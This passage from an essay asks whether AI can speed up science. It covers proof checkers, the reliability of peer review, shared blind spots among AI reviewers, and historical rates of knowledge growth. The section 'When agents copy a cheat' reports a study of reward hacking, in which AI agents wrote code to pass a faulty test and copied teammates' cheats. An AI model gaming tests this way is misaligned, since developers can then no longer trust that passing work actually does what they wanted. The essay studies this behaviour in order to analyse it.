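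*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), however, reports large gains on problems a model had never solved, after it trained on those problems without the answers. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new abilities by improving the separate steps of a task. For example, a model that gets each step of a 40-step proof right half the time would complete the proof about once in a trillion attempts, or effectively never. If practice on easier problems raised its success on each step to 90%, it would complete the proof about once in 68 attempts.

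I find this persuasive, so "sharpening" can sound more limited than it is. A model that gets each step right only some of the time can learn to produce a proof that no person or model has produced before. But it still can't learn the height of the unmeasured mountain this way.

### Which fields have good verifiers

The table ranks verifiers roughly by how clear and cheap their verdicts are, starting with the best.

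| Verifier | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker, such as Lean | The theorem follows from the stated assumptions | It may not be the theorem people had in mind |
| Program tests | The program works in the cases tested | It may fail in other cases |
| Simulation | A design works in the simulated world | The simulation may leave out something important |
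| Laboratory assay | A substance has an effect in the laboratory | It may not have that effect in a patient |
| Long clinical or social trial | People in the trial did better on average | The result may be due to chance, or not apply elsewhere |

The order is almost reversed when these methods are ranked as sources of evidence. A proof checker yields no observations of the world, while a clinical trial can reveal a side effect that nobody suspected.

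Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's axioms and any assumptions the author has added. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the theorem as written almost certainly follows from those axioms and assumptions, however long the proof is and whether or not anyone understands it.

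Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the theorem as written is the one people meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive", an AI system could refute the formal version in one line, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would correctly accept the refutation. People still have to read the definitions and the final statement, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is important, or whether its assumptions hold in the physical world.

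He and colleagues argue that verifiers of this kind stay equally reliable as models improve. I think this is true of proof checkers but less true of program tests, because a more capable model is better at finding programs that pass the tests without doing what the developer wanted.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They distinguish ratings that people give in advance from "grounded" rewards, which come from what actually happens. If an expert scores proposed experiments before anyone runs them, the AI can't learn to prefer a good idea that the expert undervalues. Their main example for mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It reached medal standard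 at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that an AI trained to reason like the experts of 300 years ago would have thought about physics in Newton's terms, and that people got beyond such ideas only by making hypotheses, running experiments and updating their principles. Without similar contact with the world, it says, an AI would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". That claim is too strong for mathematics, where a model can derive a great deal from the axioms alone, but it fits Kepler's case well.

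Outside mathematics, the difficulty is finding a reward that measures the right thing. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, but a drug can lower someone's heart rate without making them healthier. For an AI working on global warming, they suggest using the level of carbon dioxide as the reward, but so many other things affect it that it would be hard to tell whether a particular idea had helped. They propose using feedback from users to adjust the reward when it goes wrong. This would catch some mistakes, but only ones users can recognise, and sailors drinking lime juice could not have known it was nearly worthless.

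## Criticism by peers, human and artificial

Many scientific claims cannot be verified quickly. A trial of a diet may take ten years, and no experiment can show in advance which of two projects would be a better use of a laboratory's time. Until the evidence arrives, researchers rely on criticism from people who know no more than they do.

Such critics can still help if they make different mistakes from the author. An author who has read a calculation forty times may overlook a wrong sign that a colleague sees at once. Different interests also help, because a rival who would gain from disproving a result will look harder for errors than an author who hopes it is right.

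### How much another reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of missing a serious error in a paper. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that three reviewers all miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%.

Now suppose the reviewers share a blind spot that hides one error in five from all of them, and that each has a 25% chance of missing any other error. Each reviewer still misses 40% of errors overall, but adding reviewers helps much less. The table shows the chance that the whole group misses an error.

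| Reviewers | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20% |

Even a million reviewers with this blind spot would miss 20% of errors. Replacing five of the ten with reviewers who have a different blind spot would help far more. If the new reviewers also miss 20% of errors, and the two blind spots overlap only by chance, the mixed group would miss about 4%.

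### Why organised criticism made science work

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that knowledge grows through bold guesses and serious attempts to refute them. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Popper thought science was objective because scientists criticised one another in public, and he did not expect them to be impartial about their own ideas.

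The sociologist Robert Merton described the norms of a scientific community in a 1942 essay. One of them is "organised scepticism", the expectation that scientists will examine every claim by logic and evidence before accepting it. Others require them to share their findings, to judge a claim without regard to who made it, and to put the truth ahead of personal gain. Scientists may be vain or ambitious, but the community rewards them for following these norms.

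In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), Michael Strevens, another philosopher, attributes scientific progress mainly to one rule, that disputes be settled only by empirical evidence. He argues that modern science began when people agreed to this rule. A scientist may privately favour a theory because it is beautiful or fits a religious belief, but can't use those reasons in a published argument. Strevens considers the rule unreasonably narrow, since beauty might be a good guide to truth. He thinks it works because ambitious people can win only by making more precise and often tedious measurements.

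The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), attributes Europe's scientific progress after 1500 to a competitive market for ideas. Europe had many rival states, so a scholar in trouble with one ruler could often move or publish elsewhere. Scholars also wrote to one another across borders, which gave new ideas a large audience. The Catholic Church banned Galileo's book on the Earth's motion and put him under house arrest, but a publisher in the Dutch city of Leiden printed his last major work in 1638.

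These accounts disagree about how scientists need to behave. Popper wanted them to give up a theory that fails a fair test instead of making excuses for it. Strevens thinks they can be as stubborn as they like, provided they argue with evidence. A 1974 study by Ian Mitroff supports Strevens. Many of the 42 scientists he interviewed, who studied Moon rocks, thought strong commitment to one's own theory was useful, a view that also conflicts with Merton's norm of disinterestedness. Mokyr is less concerned with how scientists argue than with whether anyone has the power to silence them.

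The accounts also imply different requirements for AI systems. A single model could partly meet Popper's requirement by trying to refute its own answers. Developers could put Strevens's rule into a model's instructions, but the rule would achieve little unless the model could gather the evidence to settle a dispute. Mokyr's requirement is harder to meet inside one company's data centre, where the same people choose which models run and what counts as success.

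### How reliable is peer review?

Journals and conferences organise criticism through peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested its consistency by giving the same papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test in 2014 and analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

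Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the test with 882 papers from the 2021 conference. The two committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted the same share at random. Again, repeating the review would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 for special presentations and the other 25, with only three in common. On 24 papers, each committee's reviewers were unanimous, but the committees reached opposite decisions.

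Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Seven years later, accepted papers with higher scores had not received noticeably more citations than those with lower scores, but among rejected papers later published elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are only a rough measure of quality, and neither experiment tested how many errors the reviewers caught.

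Disagreement between reviewers has some advantages. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly if both judged papers by counting their references, and both would be wrong. When reviewers differ, a good paper that one conference rejects has a chance at the next. If every conference used copies of the same AI reviewer, a paper that the model undervalued might be rejected everywhere.

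Established scientists can also discourage criticism without rejecting papers. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to research fields after the early death of an eminent life scientist. Their working paper covers 452 such deaths. The scientists' collaborators published less in the field afterwards, while other researchers published 8.6% more on average. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

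Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader, and their working paper also describes intellectual, social and financial barriers to entry. Few rivals could have planned for these scientists' early deaths, so the deaths probably caused the change. This doesn't show that the newcomers were right or that the leaders did more harm than good. But the result fits Mokyr's view that new ideas need somewhere to compete, and it resembles Zollman's models, in which scientists with fewer connections kept testing ideas for longer.

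AIs that do research have no careers to protect, so they might criticise a famous result more freely than human scientists would. But if they are all copies of one model, there may be no outsiders among them.

### Do AI reviewers share blind spots?

AI models tend to make similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

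*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. Criticism would give a lone dissenter, whose answer a vote discards, a chance to persuade the others. This helps only if the others can recognise a right answer that they failed to produce.

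Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure shared errors by asking how many independent judges a group is worth. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the answer is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main group had ten judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, any number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The formula describes how much information the judges' average error rate contains and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

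Near-copies of a model make even more similar errors than different models do. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model, changing only the random numbers used in training. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) explains why running a model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. When small models estimated unknown quantities, each model's answers to a question varied randomly around a typical answer. Averaging many answers removes the random variation but leaves the error in the typical answer.

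Mixing models from different developers seems to help somewhat, though the evidence is inconsistent. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images, and found a correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more similar among models from the same developer, and among more accurate models. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as alike as those from a single company.

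Adding five weaker models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. A majority of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time. A group of only the three leading models from different companies did better, at 93.3%, so a group needs accurate reviewers as well as independent ones.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether adding a second model improves review by planting 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A small model from a third developer was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The study is small, and Song could not confirm that all the Claude reviews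 were unedited.

### Finding errors and judging importance

Some AI reviewers are already quite good at finding specific errors in scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 new papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and slightly altered numbers to conclusions that contradicted the paper's own results. When asked simply to write a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

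Zubeldia and colleagues also built a reviewer called Skepthical, which combines models from three companies. It runs code to check calculations and reads the cited papers. It found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics, more than any other system. In machine learning, it found 76.7% and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1%, but the difference could be due to chance. Reading the cited papers helped most in astrophysics, where the models seemed to know the literature less well. Most of the reviewers raised few false alarms.

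The test did not cover judging whether a paper was new or important, which seems to be harder for AI reviewers. In 2026 AAAI, another large AI conference, tried AI reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy but found them weak at judging which problems mattered most. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a separate audit of two models, concluded that such systems could supply comments for people to consider but should not score or screen papers.

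*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge the promise of research before anyone did it. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs in which one researcher confidently preferred one proposal by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

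With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance, though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the failures look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that the models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised the average score on the affected pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs. The order of the two proposals also affected the models' choices.

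The human judgements were not very reliable either. Before discussing the proposals in pairs, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which reached 68% only for judgements that researchers felt strongly about afterwards. A reader of a post about *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test measures whether models share experienced researchers' taste, which may be wrong. Even so, a population of AI researchers that can't tell promising projects from poor ones would waste much of its effort.

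AI systems do much better at research when their results can be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described teams of five AI agents that tried to correct problems such as deception and flattery in small language models. The agents proposed training methods, tested them, and posted the results in a shared forum. Their methods reduced all ten problems studied and worked on tests that the agents had not seen.

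Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the problems from 28 experienced researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

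Sharing results may have helped the agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum, a team working on flattery closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%, though they ran each version only once. The agents also tended to choose the same approach, and 98% of the methods for reducing flattery were of one type. In two further runs, the agents produced more novel methods when an AI judge rejected unoriginal proposals, but the results were mixed. This uniformity did less harm because the agents could use scores and automated checks to see which methods worked. In a field without such scores, they would have had to rely much more on their own judgement, which TASTE suggests is weak.

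### When agents copy a cheat

Sharing work can also spread bad methods. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could be honest, by reporting the fault or submitting a correct program that failed, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

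In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that saw the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. The models' weights never changed, so the difference came entirely from what the agents read. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

Rejecting a cheat was not enough to stop it spreading. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's attempt, which was nearly always labelled as rejected. The agents could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test.

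Warnings from honest agents worked much better because they explained what was wrong. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning about the faulty test cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six others, cheating reached 30% after three rounds without warnings and 12% with them. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

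All the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so these percentages may not apply to scientific research. The result still matters for premise 3, because AI systems that build on one another's work must also read one another's bad work. If a critic marks a result as wrong without explaining why, the next reader has to work out the reason, and some readers will copy the result.

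### More results than people can review or use

AI systems can also produce work faster than people can review it, and reviewing was already a lot of work without them. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, yearly submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold after the 2014 test, and the 2021 conference needed more than 8,000 reviewers for 9,122 papers.

If each paper needs three reviews, researchers who write one paper a month must also review three. If AI lets them write ten, they must review thirty, or about one a day. AI reviewers could do much of this work, especially searching for specific errors. But people would still have to decide which results deserved attention, and an error that AI reviewers couldn't detect would get through no matter how many of them checked the paper.

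Proof checkers such as Lean can check whether a proof is correct so that reviewers don't have to. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, argues that checking correctness misses most of what makes a proof valuable. He thinks a correct proof that nobody can understand adds little to mathematics because nobody can build on its ideas.

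Bessis's main example is a computer-checked version of Maryna Viazovska's proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The AI company Math Inc produced it in early 2026. It has 200,000 lines of code but no clear definitions or tools for others to reuse. Mathematicians who were already working on their own version were angry, partly because they would now get little credit for finishing a more useful one. Bessis says his own best contribution was a set of definitions rather than the theorems he proved with them. Other mathematicians later developed those ideas in a 700-page book.

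Other proofs can rely on a theorem even if nobody understands its proof, and Bessis accepts that a proof like this may have considerable value. His objection is stronger for methods. Mathematicians could soon follow the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and if Moshkovitz is right about the Unique Games proof, it contains a new construction that others might use. But a proof can be correct without making its ideas available to anyone, as with the 200,000 lines of code.

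AI systems might learn to extract those ideas themselves. Bessis expects them to eventually, though he wrote in early 2026 that current models had almost no ability to turn a one-off proof into reusable mathematics. If they do learn, their knowledge could keep growing even when people can't follow it. Only other AI systems could then criticize the work, and they may have the same blind spots as the systems that produced it.

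## How fast human knowledge has grown

Premise 4 uses the speed of human progress as a guide to the speed of AI progress. But human knowledge has grown at very different speeds at different times, although people had much the same brains throughout.

Human history shows that a capable brain is not enough for fast progress. The oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, which uses an older estimate of 200,000 years, describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of that time. Even if modern human brains are only 40,000 years old, as one controversial view holds, people had them for some 30,000 years before anyone settled down to farm, worked metal or built a city. In the four centuries after Kepler, people discovered that germs cause disease, worked out what stars are made of, and landed on the Moon.

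### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer thinks much of the difference comes from the number of people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology A should improve at a rate proportional to the population p:

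(dA/dt)/A = gp

Here g is each person's research productivity. Kremer also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history better technology led to larger populations rather than higher incomes. If land accounts for a third of output, doubling A lets the same land support eight times as many people at the same income. Together, the two assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size. Each doubling should then take half as long as the one before, as in the bottom row of the table based on Ord's equation.

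Kremer's population estimates show this acceleration.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | less than 0.00073% | about 95,000 years or more |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | about 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | about 950 years |
| 1960 to 1970 | 2.0% | about 34 years |

Between 10,000 BC and 1960, the world's population grew about 750-fold and its yearly growth rate rose about 450-fold. Growth has slowed since then because, Kremer argues, richer people tend to have fewer children.

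The early population figures are little more than guesses. But even if the estimate of one million people in 300,000 BC is ten times too high, the population grew by an average of only about 0.001% a year over the next 290,000 years.

A more serious problem is that technology might have accelerated for some other reason and made population grow faster too. Kremer therefore compared regions that lost contact when the seas rose after the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. If they all began with the same technology and population density, the larger regions had more people and should have progressed faster. Kremer chose a value for research productivity that gave the right population density for the Old World in 1500, then used it to predict the densities of the other regions.

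| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

According to Kremer, these regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by land area, which had a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is near Tasmania and far smaller, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Including the island lowers the probability to 1 in 120.

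This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only five regions, and they differed in more than size. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argues that Eurasia also had far more wild plants and large animals that people could domesticate. A large continent could therefore get ahead partly because it had more species. The Americas had more than six times the population density that Kremer's model predicts. Kremer suggests this may be because the discovery of farming there led quickly to related inventions.

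### What population does not explain

The relationship between population and progress often doesn't hold over shorter periods. By Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.12% a year in the thousand years before AD 1 and by 0.04% a year in the thousand years after, although the second period began with more than three times as many people. Kremer treats wars, plagues and changes in institutions as fluctuations that average out over very long periods, but they may not average out over the few decades covered by a forecast of AI research.

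Population also doesn't explain why modern science began in Europe. In 1600 Europe had about 100 million people, India 135 million and China 160 million, so local conditions mattered a great deal. This is consistent with Kremer's model, which covers the whole world because ideas can travel, and Kremer accepts that research productivity varies between countries.

Population size alone doesn't explain how fast knowledge grows. If we add up the number of people alive in each year, Kremer's estimates imply about 590 billion years of human life between 300,000 BC and 10,000 BC, and about 500 billion between 1600 and 1990. People in the first period made stone tools, clothing and cave paintings, while people in the second produced nearly all of modern science. Stone Age people died younger, so more of those years belonged to children, but that can't account for such a difference. People contributed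 far more to science per year of life when they could build on earlier work such as Newton's.

Writing helped make that possible by preserving knowledge more accurately than memory. But people had been writing for almost 5,000 years by 1600, so writing alone can't explain why science accelerated when it did. Printing, which reached Europe in the 1450s, fits the date better. Wealth frees people from farming, but most of the rise in incomes came after 1800, when modern science was already two centuries old. The institutions that Mokyr and Strevens describe appeared at about the right time. Modern science arose only once, and these changes reinforced one another, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

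AI researchers would start with the benefits of all four, so the long Stone Age stagnation is a poor guide to their speed, and the centuries since 1600 are a better one.

### Counting papers, researchers and discoveries

Even for recent centuries, the pace of growth depends on what one counts. The number of scientific papers has grown fastest. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated that it doubled every 10 to 15 years. *Could AI slow science?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives a figure of 12 years, while Lutz Bornmann and colleagues estimated in 2021 that publications grew by about 4.1% a year, doubling every 17 years. Over a century, the number of papers would grow about 320-fold if it doubled every 12 years and about 59-fold if it doubled every 17. In all of these estimates, a paper that founds a field counts the same as one that slightly improves a known result.

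The number of researchers measures effort rather than results. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) reports that the United States has more than doubled its number of researchers since the early 1970s, while economic growth has slowed. Output per person grew by about 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973, 2% from 1974 to 1999, and 1.4% since 2000, so its doubling time rose from 28 years to 50.

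Economists often prefer total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't account for. It comes closer to measuring improvements in methods, but it leaves out knowledge with no commercial use, such as the discovery of black holes. It also depends on many things besides science, and an idea can take decades to affect it.

Major discoveries offer another measure of growth. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries made between the 1910s and the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the scientists rated early and late discoveries as about equally important, despite the huge growth in funding and staff. Another analysis found that about 90% of prizewinning work was less than 20 years old in 1970, but only 50% was by 2015. Important discoveries may have become rarer, or committees may be taking longer to recognise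 them. Prizes are also a poor measure of total progress, because their number hardly changes as the amount of science grows.

Scientific growth over the same decades can look linear or exponential, depending on whether one counts major discoveries or papers. If major discoveries arrive at a constant rate, their total grows linearly, as Chollet claims science does in general.

### More researchers for the same growth

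Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared results with effort directly. They treated growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. They then divided the growth rate by this number to get research productivity.

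The best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the tendency for the number of transistors on a computer chip to double about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The study also found that research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, has fallen in farming and medicine. Across the US economy, effective research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by almost half, so research productivity is about 41 times lower. It has halved roughly every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

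These figures depend on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the roughly 2,300 transistors on Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, added 2,300, while doubling a billion transistors adds a billion. Even with 18 times as many researchers, the later doubling adds about 24,000 times as many transistors per researcher. Percentages make sense for economic growth, but nobody knows whether a field's knowledge should have to keep doubling for its progress to count as steady.

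Ritter points out that, despite its title, the paper measures how much research it takes to sustain growth and does not establish that ideas are harder to find. The easiest discoveries may be gone, but other possible causes include poor institutions and a decline in the average researcher's ability as the profession expanded. Ekerdt and Wu, quoted in Smith's *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), estimate that this expansion lowered average ability in the United States by 37% to 53%. That would cut productivity by a factor of about two, far short of the factor of 41.

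Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that easy discoveries are running out across science, because new tools keep opening new fields. Genetics and computer science, for example, are about a century old or less. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that discoveries may get harder within a field. Bloom and colleagues' results for chips and crops fit this because each follows one established line of work.

### The burden of knowledge

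Researchers may also produce less because they have more to learn first, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) summarises Jones's study of 294 Nobel-winning scientists and notable inventors. They were most likely to make a major advance at about age 32 in 1900 and 38 in 2000. Productivity after 40 declined in the same way at both dates, so the change came from a later start. Nobel winners were also about four years older when they received their doctorates.

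Losing six years shortens a 35-year career by only about a sixth. If the burden of knowledge explains much of the fall in research productivity, it must therefore do so mainly in other ways. For example, researchers can specialise more narrowly, but then they need larger teams to cover the same ground.

Mesoudi put rising learning costs into Henrich's model of how skills grow or shrink, replacing the fixed copying loss α with one that grows with the amount there is to learn, z:

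Δz = −αz + β(0.577 + ln N)

Knowledge then stops growing when it reaches

z = (β/α)(0.577 + ln N)

Increasing the population from 100 people to 10,000 raises this ceiling by only 89%, whatever the values of α and β.

In a second model, people have a limited amount of lifetime effort to spend on learning and inventing. Each idea builds on the one before, so they have to learn the old ones first. Suppose a person has 1,000 units of effort, learning an old idea takes 5, and trying out a new one takes 10. After learning 198 old ideas, the person has just enough effort left to try a new one. Once there are more old ideas than that, nobody can add another, however many people there are. Better teaching or inventions such as printing can reduce the effort needed and make knowledge grow very quickly for a while, but it still reaches a limit because learning always takes some effort. The model has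 only one chain of ideas, whereas real researchers can specialise or combine ideas from different fields.

Mesoudi had to assume that learning existing knowledge always takes some minimum effort, because otherwise knowledge would grow forever. AI systems can acquire existing knowledge with almost no such effort, because developers can copy a trained model. So neither Jones's delay nor Mesoudi's ceiling should apply to anything the model learned well in training.

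Both could still apply to later discoveries, which AI systems would have to learn afresh. Forethought's paradigm tax suggests that this could take a lot of resources, and the faster AI researchers made discoveries, the more often it would be necessary. The *TASTE* results also suggest that absorbing the literature doesn't guarantee good judgement about what to study next.

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

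In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used an index based on citations and reported that papers and patents had become less likely to take their fields in new directions. Suppose eight later papers cite a discovery but not the earlier work it built on, two cite both, and ten cite only the earlier work. The index is then (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3. A score of 1 means that the discovery completely replaced what came before, and −1 means that everyone who cited it also cited its predecessors.

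According to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *科学"大减速"* (2026) ("Science's 'great slowdown'"), the study covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from 1945 to 2010. Average scores fell by 79% to 100%, depending on the field.

Changes in citation habits could explain part of the fall. Modern papers have longer reference lists, so they are more likely to cite a discovery's predecessors along with the discovery itself, which lowers its score. Vincent Holst and colleagues raised a different problem in 2024. When a database lists no references for a paper, later papers can't be counted as citing its predecessors, so it gets a perfect score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such records are more common among older papers. If they made up 20% of old records and 5% of new ones, and every other paper scored 0, the average would fall by 75% even if science had not changed. Park and colleagues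 replied that the decline remains when they allow for this problem.

The index also misses some important advances. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it doesn't count AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as disruptive. Even if the average did fall, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant, and their share shrank because the total grew. Park and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that the extra papers added little than that science produced fewer breakthroughs.

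### Will AI reverse the decline?

Narayanan and Kapoor call the gap between growing output and flat or slowing progress the "production-progress paradox". They argue that the growing number of papers may be part of the cause. Scientists can read only so much, so in a crowded field they concentrate on papers that are already famous, and unusual ideas are unlikely to get noticed. Universities also reward people for publishing often, which discourages risky projects. If so, using AI to write more papers would do little to speed up progress.

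There is some evidence for this concern. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that the number of papers on the preprint server arXiv had grown, but the papers did not seem to contain more results. Brand also found that errors in mathematical theorems had not become less common since 2022. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study by James Evans and colleagues in which scientists who used AI published more, received more citations and were promoted sooner, but their work covered a narrower range of questions. The study shows only a correlation, so AI may be more popular in fields that were already crowded.

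Smith, an economics writer, expects AI to reverse the decline. Human researchers are scarce and take decades to train, whereas developers can add AI researchers by building more data centres. AI researchers could work on many questions at once and tell human scientists where the frontier is. If they can read every paper, unusual ideas should also be less likely to go unnoticed, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But the agents that Chen and colleagues tested read one another's results and still converged on nearly identical methods, so reading widely doesn't ensure variety. If discoveries get harder as people make more of them, a much larger workforce would also use up the easy ones sooner.

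*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, looked for a change of pace in public records up to August 2026. The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws in software. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in just over seven months of 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. But the number of flaws may overstate their importance. A database covering software in general listed 45% more new flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Attackers may simply not have exploited some of the new flaws yet.

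METR also found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up. AI had already helped solve three problems from well-known lists that year, before the Navier–Stokes and Unique Games results. Monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, roughly doubled between January and July, though an increase in papers doesn't necessarily mean faster progress.

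METR found no clear acceleration in seven public records of improvements to algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, kept improving at about its usual rate. This is surprising, because such improvements are easy to test. AI companies may be keeping their best ones secret, or people may have spent more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to improve algorithms.

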